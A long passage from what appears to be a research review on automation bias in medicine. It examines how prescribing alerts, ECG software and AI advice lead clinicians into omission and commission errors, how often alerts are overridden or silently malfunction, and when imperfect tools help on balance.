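The studies of prescription review leave open whether false alerts mislead qualified clinicians as well as students. Other AI experiments in hospital medicine, not all of which used language models, help answer this. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians chose doses of fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. One version of the AI named treatments to avoid, much as a prescribing alert does. When it wrongly advised against good treatments, clinicians chose those treatments in 4.1% of decisions, compared with 15.5% without the AI. This is a drop of nearly three quarters, although the clinicians may have chosen other reasonable treatments in some of these cases.

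The absence of advice may also affect clinicians' decisions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which clinicians chose the right treatment for acute respiratory failure 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time with inaccurate AI predictions. When the system withheld those predictions, accuracy recovered, but clinicians were more likely to leave patients untreated who needed treatment. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, as a prescriber might when no alert appears.

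Intensive-care doctors were much better at rejecting dangerous advice in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). In a mock ward, 38 doctors each examined six simulated patients with sepsis, using a mannequin, and chose doses of fluid and a vasopressor. They then saw doses that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had written them and made two of the six sets unsafe. When asked about the system giving these doses automatically, the doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

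These doctors had several advantages over Lyell's students. They worked in intensive care, they had already chosen a dose themselves, and the unsafe recommendations were extreme overdoses or underdoses. The researchers also asked them whether each recommendation should be stopped, which prompts a doctor to make the check that automation bias would otherwise lead them to skip. An alert that gives a plausible but mistaken reason to avoid a drug is harder to reject than these recommendations were.

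The doctors' final doses are less reassuring. Festor and colleagues measured how far each doctor moved from their own first dose towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (complete adoption). By this measure, unsafe recommendations did not influence doctors significantly less than safe ones. The study included only 76 unsafe recommendations, so it could have missed a difference. But a doctor can refuse an extreme dose and still prescribe more than they first intended.

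Wrong advice can also be hard to detect, because a doctor who follows it and withholds a drug doesn't see whether the drug would have worked. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 doctors to treat 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered.

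The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the others, so many patients went without a treatment that would have helped them. Afterwards, the doctors still rated the drug as more effective in the "highly sensitive" group (69.5 out of 100, against 51). In a second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. Another 118 doctors also gave it more often to the "highly sensitive" patients, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for them and 47.2 for the rest, although the correct rating was zero for both groups.

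The doctors knew nothing else about the patients or the disease, so it was reasonable to rely on the labels at first. By the end, they had seen 60 outcomes that could have shown them the labels were wrong. Vinas and colleagues point out that doctors in practice have much more information about each patient. Doctors in practice also rarely get such quick, clear feedback on whether withholding a drug was a mistake.

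## Do prescribers over-rely on alerts in practice, when they override so many?

Prescribers override most of the alerts they see, often for good reason, so they probably follow fewer false alerts in ordinary work than the students in Lyell's experiment did. But override rates only cover alerts that appear, and a prescriber who dismisses most warnings may still assume that an order is safe when no warning comes. Omission errors would then be the more likely danger in practice, though nobody seems to have measured how often they happen for this reason. Some hospital alerts have failed for years before anyone noticed, and the researchers who investigated counted the missing alerts but not the errors that may have followed.

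### Why prescribers override alerts

The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue. *Reducing Alert Fatigue by Sharing Low-Level Alerts With Patients* defines this as the mental state that results when alerts take up too much time and mental energy, which can lead clinicians to dismiss relevant warnings along with irrelevant ones. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026), overriding can also become a habit, so that clinicians overlook alerts that could have prevented harm.

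Prescribers override warnings about drug interactions especially often. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023), hospital doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 such alerts. Other studies found rates between 88% and 96%, apart from an earlier one that found 58%. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (2018), Bell, Garfield and colleagues watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in England override 69% of 199 alerts of various kinds.

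Many overrides are correct. The review *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that doctors in intensive care override about 90% of interaction alerts, and that about 84% of those overrides seem appropriate because the alerts are minor. Out of 100 alerts, doctors therefore rightly dismiss about 76, wrongly dismiss about 14 and accept 10. Even if all 10 accepted alerts were worth acting on, doctors dismissed 14 of the 24 important alerts, which is more than half. In an older study of outpatient care around Boston, summarised in Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat*, prescribers overrode 52% of alerts, and 53% of those overrides were appropriate.

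Prescribers do respond to some alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined a warning about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. From 2020 to 2024, prescribers overrode only 37% of 2,361 alerts. They overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before and, by subtraction, 4% of the rest. Many prescribers evidently considered the patient's history, although earlier use does not prove that the drug is safe. By contrast, in *Evaluation of Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Sedative-Hypnotic Prescribing in Older Adults*, prescribers followed just 1% of outpatient alerts and 3% of inpatient alerts about sedatives for older people.

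*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) surveyed doctors and dentists at a Japanese university hospital. Of the 150 prescribers who answered, about three quarters found alerts useful, but 81% thought there were too many and 55% sometimes dismissed them without looking at the content. Only a quarter of the staff contacted took part, so people with strong views about alerts may be over-represented.

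### How both findings can be true

The students in Lyell's study saw a handful of alerts and had heard that the alerts were highly accurate. Working prescribers see many more and learn that most are unimportant, so a false alert should be less likely to mislead them. The 57-point rise in commission errors among the students therefore probably overstates the effect on a busy ward. Override rates can't confirm this, because they don't show how many of the accepted alerts were false.

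Alerts can still keep patients from drugs they need. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, describe a trial of an alert that made it very hard to order the anticoagulant warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. Some patients who needed the antibiotic got it late, and others had their warfarin stopped inadvertently. But the alert obstructed the order as well as warning about it, so the delays don't show that prescribers believed the warning.

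Omission errors happen on orders that raise no alert, and override rates exclude those orders. At the hospital where doctors overrode 92% of interaction alerts, at least 85,000 of their 92,272 orders raised no such alert. The 92% figure doesn't show whether a doctor would have spotted a dangerous combination among those 85,000.

Frequent, trivial warnings may even make prescribers more reassured when no alert appears. Prescribers learn that the software warns too readily, which gives them no reason to suspect that it misses things. They might assume that software that flags minor risks would certainly flag a major one. The Shanghai pharmacists in Liu's experiment raised no objection to any prescription that their language model had passed, which is consistent with this explanation. However, prescribers who think the software is useless might check every order independently, and they would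 override just as many alerts.

Field studies have measured override rates and, less precisely, how many overrides are appropriate. Lyell's experiment measured how students respond when an alert is missing. These results suggest, but do not directly show, that working prescribers take the absence of an alert to mean a prescription is safe, and so make more omission errors than commission errors.

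Prescribers' accounts of their own mistakes don't settle whether they over-rely on alerts. For *The causes of prescribing errors in English general practices* (2013), Slight, Howard and colleagues interviewed 34 people about 70 possible errors. The computer-related causes they identified were choosing the wrong drug from an on-screen list and overriding alerts. One nurse said that too many warnings make people "a bit more cavalier". Relying on the absence of an alert was not among the causes, but interviews are a poor way to detect it, because people who may remember dismissing a warning are unlikely to remember being reassured when none appeared.

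### When alerts appear during a consultation

Hayward, Thomson and colleagues (2013), in *‘Too much, too late’*, filmed eight general practitioners at three UK practices during 112 consultations. The doctors issued 132 prescriptions, and 81 of these (61%) triggered at least one alert. Three of the 117 alerts led the doctor to check the prescription, and none led to a change.

The alerts came too late to help with the decision, after the doctor had made a diagnosis, discussed treatment and agreed on a plan with the patient. Some doctors had also explained how to take the medicine and printed a leaflet. Changing the prescription would have meant reopening a conversation that both doctor and patient thought was over, so a doctor might dismiss an alert even without being tired of alerts in general.

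The study does not show how many of the 117 alerts the doctors should have acted on. Only 55 were safety alerts, according to Pulse's *GPs only act on 2% of computer prescribing alerts, says study*. Tony Avery, a professor of primary care, told the magazine it was unclear whether the doctors had ignored any serious alerts.

These doctors chose the treatment before the software showed an alert, so they did not leave that choice to the software. They could still have relied on it to catch a dangerous interaction or an allergy. The other 51 prescriptions raised no alert, and it is impossible to tell from a video whether the doctor had considered those risks or was reassured by the lack of an alert.

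### Alerts that stopped working

Software faults can help researchers study omission errors in practice, because prescribers who don't know about a fault will keep expecting the alert. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016), Wright, Hickman and colleagues investigated four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They estimated how many alerts each fault had suppressed or added by comparing daily alert counts with those from normal periods.

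| Alert affected | Duration of fault | Estimated effect | How the fault came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid tests for patients on amiodarone | Over 3 years | 9,774 missing alerts | By chance, during a demonstration |
| Lead tests for two-year-olds | 850 days | 176,708 missing alerts | Researchers reviewed charts of all 201 alerts |
| All reminders, after a software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts | Users reported it immediately |
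| Aspirin and similar drugs for heart disease | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts | Users reported it almost immediately |

Amiodarone, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, can disturb the thyroid gland, so the hospital wanted patients on it to have a thyroid test every year. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed, but nobody updated the rule behind the alert. Existing patients kept the old code, and their alerts continued. Patients who started the drug later got no alerts, but theirs would not have been due until they had taken it for a year, so the number of alerts declined slowly, with no sudden drop to notice. The fault lasted until February 2013.

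The lead-test alert stopped firing because someone, apparently by accident, had added conditions to its rule that no child could meet. Someone later removed the conditions without recording the change, and the alert was working again before the researchers discovered the failure.

Users complained about extra alerts but not about missing ones. The alert for lead testing appeared only when a child had no recent test result, so a doctor who always ordered the test on time would seldom have seen it and would not have noticed its absence. The lack of complaints therefore does not show that doctors had been relying on the missing alerts and forgot the tests without them.

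Wright and colleagues did not report whether patients missed tests or received the wrong treatment because of these faults. The amiodarone fault would have allowed a useful comparison, because the alert worked for some patients and failed for others in the same hospital. A lower testing rate among the patients without alerts would have shown that the alert helped. Showing that reliance on the alert did harm would also require that rate to be lower than the rate among similar patients whose doctors had never had such an alert.

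Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found the same patterns of malfunction across organisations and record systems. In the 2016 survey of 29 hospital information officers, 27 said their organisation had experienced at least one malfunction, and 24 said users' reports had revealed some. The respondents were volunteers from a professional mailing list, so the survey can't show how common malfunctions are. It probably missed many silent ones, since users rarely report those.

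Some later faults concerned unsafe prescriptions more directly. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases in which software mishandled the way a patient takes a drug. One organisation's system gave no warning when a doctor prescribed an injected anticoagulant for a patient who was already taking one by mouth. At several others, the software failed to suggest a beta-blocker for heart patients who used timolol eye drops. Timolol is a beta-blocker, but the drops treat glaucoma and do not replace a beta-blocker taken for the heart.

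In three of the nine cases, prescribers revealed that an alert was false in the comments they typed when overriding it, such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!" When an alert fails to appear, they have nowhere to comment. One silent fault, in an alert about stop-smoking treatments, was discovered only because a researcher saw a Facebook advertisement for a nasal spray and wondered how the software would classify it. The nine case descriptions give no figures for prescribing errors or harm to patients.

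### What happened after alerts were removed

Takizawa's hospital removed two unpopular alerts that had been appearing about 13,000 times a month. One marked a drug as "powerful". The other warned that the hospital would receive less money for a prescription of seven or more drugs, under a government measure to discourage excessive prescribing. Takizawa and colleagues compared prescribing in the 12 months before and after the change.

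Their abstract reports no significant change in prescribing, but in their results the share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs rose significantly, by 0.52 percentage points (p = 0.0096). The share with powerful drugs did not jump, and it then fell gradually. The alert about seven or more drugs may therefore have been restraining some prescribers even though they disliked it. The study had no comparison hospital, so something else could have caused the rise, and a prescription for seven drugs is not necessarily an error.

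In a Dutch trial, intensive care units kept only the drug interaction alerts that mattered most for their patients. Doctors then gave 12% to 14% fewer high-risk drug combinations, according to the review of interactions in critically ill patients. This supports the idea that trivial alerts distract from serious ones, but it doesn't show whether doctors became less careful about the combinations that no longer raised an alert. Knight (2019) studied a similar change at a Baltimore hospital, but compared how often alerts appeared and were accepted, which can't reveal errors in orders without an alert.

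Another trial, in 60 Chicago primary care practices, tested decision support that discouraged unnecessary tests and treatment for older people. HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) reports that over the 12 months after the support ended, the reduction in prostate cancer screening did not last but the reduction in urine testing did, so some habits evidently survive without prompts. A return to old habits doesn't demonstrate automation bias, because it could mean only that a helpful prompt had gone. Clinicians who know that a prompt has gone can start checking for themselves, but they have no reason to do so when an alert fails without their knowledge.

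This evidence is much thinner than the evidence for ECGs. The three studies that traced ECG software errors into patients' records did not compare clinicians with and without the software, but they showed how often clinicians failed to correct it and what happened to patients. No study appears to have done the same for missed prescribing alerts.

In a pilot that began in Utah in October 2026, software prescribes acne creams and gels and physicians only check its work. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. They review those for the next 400 patients afterwards, in weekly checks, and then at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* says the company must report how often the physicians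 agree with the software. As with unedited ECG reports, agreement alone won't show how carefully the physicians checked.

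## Can a tool that misleads clinicians still help on balance?

It can, if it is right often enough. Based on figures from the main experiments, software that reads ECGs or warns of dangerous drugs needs to be right only about 40% of the time for its help to outweigh its harm. Goddard and colleagues found in their review that most decision support was right 80% to 90% of the time, and that overall performance usually improved despite the new errors. But the limit on false alerts about safe drugs is much stricter, and average performance can improve even when a few patients are seriously harmed. More accurate software can also reduce total errors while clinicians catch a smaller share of those that remain.

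### The break-even point

Suppose that a correct output raises clinicians' accuracy by G percentage points compared with working unaided, and a wrong output lowers it by L points. If the software is right in a proportion p of cases, average accuracy changes by

pG − (1 − p)L

percentage points. The two terms cancel out when p equals L / (G + L). This is the break-even point: software that is right more often than this raises average accuracy, and software that is right less often lowers it.

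Tsai's residents gained 15 percentage points in accuracy when the software was right (G) and lost 9 when it was wrong (L), so the break-even point is software that is right 9 / 24, or 37.5%, of the time. If the software read 1,000 ECGs and got 375 right, the residents would gain about 56 correct readings from its correct diagnoses and lose about 56 to its wrong ones. If it got 900 right, they would gain 135 and lose 9.

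The same calculation works for the prescribing experiments:

| | Unaided accuracy | G | L | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai's residents, reading ECGs | 53% to 57% | 15 | 9 | 37.5% |
| Lyell and colleagues, avoiding dangerous drugs | 50.9% | 40.8 | 28.7 | 41% |
| Lyell and colleagues, prescribing safe drugs | 92.6% | 2.1 | 56.9 | 96% |
| Goddard, choosing a treatment | 50.4% | 18.7 | 17.3 | 48% |

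Without alerts, Lyell's students seldom withheld the safe drug, so software that correctly gave no alert could hardly improve their accuracy, while a false alert could lower it a great deal. The software would have to give no alert for at least 96% of safe drugs to avoid lowering average accuracy on them. Even that figure is uncertain, because the 2.1-point gain from correctly giving no alert could be due to chance, and if there is no gain, any false alert would lower the average.

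If clinicians are equally likely to adopt right and wrong advice, the break-even point equals their unaided accuracy, however often they adopt advice. The software then helps only if it is right more often than they are. The general practitioners in Goddard's study came close to this, with a break-even point of 48% and an unaided accuracy of 50.4%. The residents in Tsai's study were more selective, so a program slightly less accurate than they were could still have helped them.

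Tsai's figures also closely predict Goddard's overall result. With advice that is right 70% of the time, they give a gain of 0.7 × 15 − 0.3 × 9, or 7.8 points, and Goddard's doctors gained 7.9. This is partly a coincidence, because Goddard's doctors gained more from right advice than Tsai's residents did and lost more to wrong advice, and the two differences cancel out at 70%. With advice that is right 45% of the time, Tsai's figures predict a small gain and Goddard's a small loss.

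Research outside medicine puts the threshold higher. Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people a task with two possible answers and an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The 85% and 96% aids improved performance, but the 60% aid did not. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold at about 75%, and warns that people may keep relying on an aid below that level when they would do better to ignore it. These thresholds don't transfer directly to ECGs. Guessing between two answers is right half the time, so an aid that is right 60% of the time adds little. But an ECG has many possible diagnoses, and a printout that is right 60% of the time narrows them down considerably.

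Some ECG software may be about that accurate. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues, 2025) found mistakes in about 39% of automated readings from 526 patients. At 61% accuracy, the gain predicted from Tsai's figures is 5.6 points.

Bartlett and McCarley also found that people used the 60% aid almost as well as possible, by mostly disregarding it, but missed much of the benefit the 96% aid could have given them. A very accurate tool may therefore help less than it could because its users reject too much good advice.

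### Errors of unequal cost

The break-even formula gives a missed heart attack the same weight as an unnecessary blood test. *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* describes an older study of 200 ECGs recorded before patients reached hospital, half of which showed a heart attack that needed emergency treatment. The software raised no false alarms but missed 42 of the 100 heart attacks. It was right on 79% of the ECGs, well above the break-even point for Tsai's residents, but each error could have delayed urgent treatment. The danger depends partly on the wording, because a wrong reading of "normal" gives a reader more reason to feel reassured than the most common wrong statements in this study, which were that the recording was too poor to interpret or that the ECG was abnormal but unconfirmed.

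We can allow for such differences by giving the errors that software causes more weight than those it prevents. If an error it causes does five times as much harm as one it prevents, L becomes 45 for Tsai's residents and the break-even point rises from 37.5% to 75%. With a weight of ten, it rises to 86%. According to Emergency Medicine Cases' *ECG Computer interpretation errors*, ECG software becomes less accurate as the clinical importance of the finding increases, so software that passes the test on ECGs overall might fail it on emergencies.

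For prescribing, whether alerts help on balance also depends on how many prescriptions are dangerous. In a hypothetical clinic, 20 of 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous, and the software warns about all 20 and about 49 (5%) of the 980 safe ones. If the prescribers responded as Lyell's students did, the warnings would prevent about 8 dangerous prescriptions and lead prescribers to withhold about 28 safe drugs. The software would then be worthwhile only if giving a dangerous drug were more than about 3.4 times as harmful as withholding a safe one. That is plausible for a potentially lethal combination, but not if the safe drug is the patient's only treatment for a serious infection. Working prescribers override most alerts, so they would probably avoid fewer dangerous prescriptions and withhold fewer safe drugs.

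Accuracy can also be the wrong measure. For the residents in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, L would be close to zero, so almost any software would pass the test, even though the wrong printout changed their choice of treatment.

### When the software improves

Tsai measured G and L with a single set of automated diagnoses, and both could change with better software. Lyell and colleagues warn that highly accurate automation increases automation bias, leaving clinicians less able to detect its failures. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality makes the same point about AI models that rarely err. If they are right, L will be larger for a very accurate program than for the one in Tsai's trial.

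The residents were right unaided on 57% of the ECGs that the software misread, so its wrong diagnoses could lower their accuracy on those ECGs by at most 57 points. If L reached that maximum and G stayed at 15, the break-even point would be 57 / 72, or 79%. A program that was right 95% of the time would still raise overall accuracy by about 11 points, even if every wrong diagnosis misled every resident.

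A similar calculation shows how many errors remain after doctors have reviewed the software's diagnoses. In the Swedish study by Lindow and colleagues, 9% of automated diagnoses of atrial fibrillation or flutter were wrong, and doctors accepted 47% of the wrong ones whose review was on record. Multiplying the two gives 4.2%. The second column below is invented, and shows what might happen if the software became much more accurate and doctors came to trust it almost completely:

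| Per 1,000 automated diagnoses | Swedish rates | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 90 (9%) | 10 (1%) |
| Share of wrong diagnoses accepted | 47% | 90% |
| Corrected by doctors | 48 | 1 |
| Still wrong after review | 42 (4.2%) | 9 (0.9%) |

Doctors in the invented case rely on the software far more and catch only one error in ten, but their patients receive less than a quarter as many wrong diagnoses.

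Greater reliance on the software can cancel out a smaller improvement in its accuracy. If its error rate fell from 9% to 6% but doctors accepted over 70% of the wrong diagnoses, more errors would remain than in Sweden. With an error rate below 4.2%, fewer would remain even if doctors accepted every wrong diagnosis.

The field studies show a milder version of this pattern. In Bogun's hospital study, physicians left only 24% of the software's errors uncorrected, but it made so many that 8.5% of the patients it labelled with atrial fibrillation kept a wrong diagnosis. The Swedish doctors left twice that share uncorrected, but their software made fewer errors, so only 4.2% of the patients it labelled kept a wrong diagnosis. The studies differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show that better software made doctors less careful.

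*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) used the same multiplication to simulate how nurses' errors would change with the accuracy of an AI tool. It estimated people's reliance on such tools from three experiments in which 3,502 people recruited online predicted the outcomes of speed dates with an algorithm's help. Their reliance rose by only about 2 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the algorithm's accuracy, so errors in the simulation fell steadily as the tool improved. For novices doing complex tasks, the simulated error rate was 41% with a tool that was 50% accurate, 26% at 70% accuracy and 9% at 90%.

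These numbers are illustrative, since the experiments' participants were not clinicians and Tajima assumed the effects of experience and task complexity instead of estimating them from the data. Short experiments also can't show what happens to a clinician's attention after years with a tool that rarely fails.

The multiplication also leaves out the errors clinicians make when they overrule correct output. When Tajima added these, experienced clinicians who were right 80% of the time on their own made errors in 8.6% of simple tasks even with a perfect tool, because they sometimes replaced its answer with a wrong one. Relying more on very accurate software would reduce such errors, so the benefit in the invented ECG case could be larger than the table shows.

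### Who benefits and who is harmed

The harm from software often falls on particular groups of patients. At NewYork-Presbyterian, the automated rhythm diagnosis was right only 25% of the time for patients with pacemakers. If Tsai's figures applied to these patients, the software would lower clinicians' accuracy on their ECGs by 3 percentage points, even if it raised accuracy for everyone else. The true effect could be smaller, because the software usually just omitted the underlying rhythm, which may mislead clinicians less than a false statement.

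Clinicians also differ in how much they benefit. In *Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals* (Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2023), automated diagnoses improved the accuracy of medical students by 19.9%, nurses by 16.1% and fellows, who had the most training in cardiology, by 10%. These figures come from *When—and where—can ECG algorithms help humans?*, a page by GE HealthCare, which sells ECG machines.

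Less accurate readers have more room to improve. *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information* cites a median unaided accuracy of 42% for medical students and about 75% for cardiologists. Correct automated diagnoses could therefore raise a typical student's accuracy by up to 58 percentage points and a typical cardiologist's by up to 25. Wrong ones could lower the student's accuracy by up to 42 points and the cardiologist's by up to 75. The averages on GE HealthCare's page don't show how close either group came to these limits.

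### Average benefit and rare harm

One response to these calculations is to concentrate on making the software more accurate. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises the argument of a scholar named Price that rushed health care systems leave clinicians little room for the careful oversight that current rules expect. In the short term, Price would give clinicians a clearer and more limited role in checking AI, with training and support. In the long term, Price would have regulators evaluate medical AI as a tool that can work without constant oversight. The invented ECG case supports this view, because doctors there review 1,000 diagnoses to correct one, while the improvement in the software removes 80 errors before any doctor sees them.

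*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) argues that asking clinicians to approve AI output shifts responsibility for its safety from developers to doctors, who can't reliably catch its mistakes. In one example, an AI tool flags a thyroid nodule as highly suspicious when the doctor thinks it is a harmless cyst. Accepting the result could lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but rejecting it means extra documentation and possible liability if the tool is right, so even a doctor who notices a mistake has reasons to go along with it. *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) also warns against relying on clinicians' vigilance to keep AI safe.

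Neither side expects doctors to catch most rare errors, so the disagreement is about whether patients need separate protection from them. The average error rate can't settle this, because nine remaining errors in 1,000 might be minor and scattered, or they might all be missed emergencies in patients with the same uncommon condition. Hospitals also discover software faults partly through doctors' corrections. If doctors correct 48 diagnoses per 1,000, someone could notice that many involve the same kind of tracing, but if they correct only one per 1,000, the pattern could go unnoticed for years.

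More accurate software can be used alongside separate safeguards, and a safeguard doesn't have to recheck everything. Lindow and colleagues suggest that the service that already supervises anticoagulant treatment in Sweden could have expert readers check the ECGs of patients referred to it. The experts would then spend their time on patients whom a false diagnosis was about to put at risk of bleeding, no matter how much the first doctor had trusted the printout. This check would not help patients whose atrial fibrillation the software had missed, because nobody would refer them.

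## Why do trained clinicians accept wrong output?

Several causes probably contribute. The best-supported cause is reduced checking. Prescribers look up fewer drugs when they think software is also checking, especially drugs it hasn't flagged. Some look at the right evidence but fail to take it in. The evidence that clinicians rely on software because they are overloaded is weaker, and no ECG experiment has directly tested whether readers keep to the first diagnosis they see. Much of the evidence comes from the prescribing experiment with 120 medical students, so it applies most directly to people at the start of their careers.

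### Less checking

The simulated prescribing system in that experiment logged which pages of the drug reference each student opened, and for how long. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) compared these logs with the students' errors. It excluded the interrupted scenarios, leaving 240 with no alerts, 240 with correct alerts and 240 with incorrect alerts.

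When students used the reference, they spent 34% of their time in it with no alerts, 26.6% with wrong alerts and 18.2% with correct ones. The low figure for correct alerts is not necessarily a problem, since a student who already knows which drug is dangerous has less to look for. But with wrong alerts, students still had a dangerous drug to find and spent less time looking than with no alerts.

These averages exclude the third of scenarios in which students opened no pages. Students varied widely: 34 of them opened at least one page in every scenario, and 11 never opened any. A more direct measure is whether a student opened the page about the drug that mattered:

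| | Opened the drug's page | Errors if opened | Errors if not opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous drug, no alerts | 47.1% | 35.4% | 57.5% |
| Dangerous drug, right alert | 44.2% | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Dangerous drug, missed alert | 15.4% | 45.9% | 82.8% |
| Safe drug, false alert | 48.9% | 45.9% | 82.8% |

(The error rates in the last two rows are the same by coincidence.)

Students opened the page for a flagged drug nearly half the time, whether the alert was right or wrong. They opened the page for the dangerous drug about as often when they had no alerts at all, but only 15.4% of the time when the software gave alerts and failed to flag that drug. The false alert in the same scenario as the missed drug may have contributed to the drop. The alerts therefore seem to have changed both where and how much students looked.

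Lyell and colleagues consider it very likely that reduced checking caused errors. However, students chose whether to open a page, and those who did may have been more careful in general. A student who doubts an alert is also more likely to look up the drug and to override the alert.

Opening fewer pages probably doesn't explain all the harm. In these scenarios, missed alerts raised the omission error rate by 30 percentage points, from 47.1% to 77.1%. Without alerts, students who opened the dangerous drug's page had an error rate 22 points lower than those who didn't. If opening the page always helped that much, the 32-point fall in how often students opened it would account for only about 7 of the 30 points. Seven is probably an underestimate, because students who already knew the drug was dangerous had no need to open its page.

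But students also did worse when they relied on their own knowledge. Without alerts, they left the dangerous drug's page unopened 127 times and still avoided the drug in 54 of those scenarios. With wrong alerts, they left the page unopened 203 times and avoided the drug in only 35. A lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation, because the same students took part in both conditions and the researchers rotated the patient scenarios between them. With wrong alerts, the students seem to have thought less about the drugs as well as looking up fewer of them.

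### Looking but not seeing

Students sometimes made errors even after opening the right page. When the software failed to flag the dangerous drug, they prescribed it in 17 of the 37 scenarios (46%) in which they had opened the page that showed the problem, compared with 40 of 113 (35%) without alerts. They also followed a false alert in 51 of the 111 scenarios (45.9%) in which they had opened the page that contradicted it.

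One explanation is inattentional blindness, or "looking but not seeing", in which people look straight at something but don't notice it because their attention is elsewhere. A student might open a drug's page out of habit, expect the drug to be safe because the software raised no alert, and skim past the line that rules it out for this patient.

The students' results are only weak evidence for this. The difference between 46% and 35% could easily be due to chance (a rough test gives p = 0.25). The 35% also shows that students often failed to use the information even without software to rely on, perhaps because they misunderstood the page or didn't connect it with the patient's history. Where a page contradicted a false alert only by not mentioning the danger, students may also have obeyed the alert because they suspected they had missed something and thought withholding the drug was safer.

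*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) tested the idea more directly, though not in medicine. In the second experiment, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and students could check its diagnoses by clicking on readings such as gas flows. At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as a student accepted or rejected it, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had checked and what they had shown.

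Eleven students accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not checked all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of those could not correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the wrong diagnosis, but the flow had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and accepted its diagnosis anyway. By contrast, just four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had trouble recalling the readings.

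The students answered these questions after making their decision, so some may have noticed the low flow and later misremembered it. The team's first experiment makes this less likely to be the full explanation. Students who caught a wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they did when the aid was right, but those who missed it did not slow down, even if they had looked at the contradictory readings. The numbers are small and the participants weren't clinicians, but the results suggest that a record of a doctor opening a tracing or a drug reference is weak evidence that they checked it.

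### Overload or saved effort?

Mental overload may not be the main cause of automation bias. If it were, the people under the greatest strain should make the most errors, because they would leave more of the work to software. But in a 2018 analysis of the same prescribing experiment, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera found that students who made omission errors had a lower cognitive load (the demand a task places on the mind) than students who avoided them. Lyell and colleagues note in the later paper that load did not differ between students who made commission errors and those who didn't.

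They interpret this as a sign that people are "cognitive misers", who prefer quick, adequate thinking to slower, more accurate thinking. On this view, the students missed dangerous drugs because they put in less effort than they could have.

A correlation can't establish that low load caused the errors. Finding a dangerous drug creates extra work, because the student has to look it up, compare it with the patient's history and decide what to do. A student who misses the drug avoids this work and may find the task easy, so the error would have caused the low load. Students who knew less might also have made more mistakes and found the task easier because they saw fewer complications. The students had no time limit and no other patients to think about, so the result is weak evidence of what happens when clinicians are overloaded.

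The experiment's interruptions and complex scenarios are a better test of cause and effect because the researchers imposed them. Neither had a detectable effect on automation bias. The complex scenarios were more mentally demanding, and the share of time that students spent in the reference fell from 33.6% to 19.5%, partly because entering eight prescriptions takes longer than entering three. Multiplying these shares by the median time for each kind of scenario gives roughly a minute of reading in both, but in the complex scenarios that minute had to cover eight medicines instead of three. Lyell and colleagues find it puzzling that errors did not increase, and suggest that even the simple scenarios may have been demanding enough to produce automation bias.

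These results do not fit well with the earlier review in which Lyell and Coiera concluded that automation bias appears to be associated with cognitive load and suggested reducing that load.

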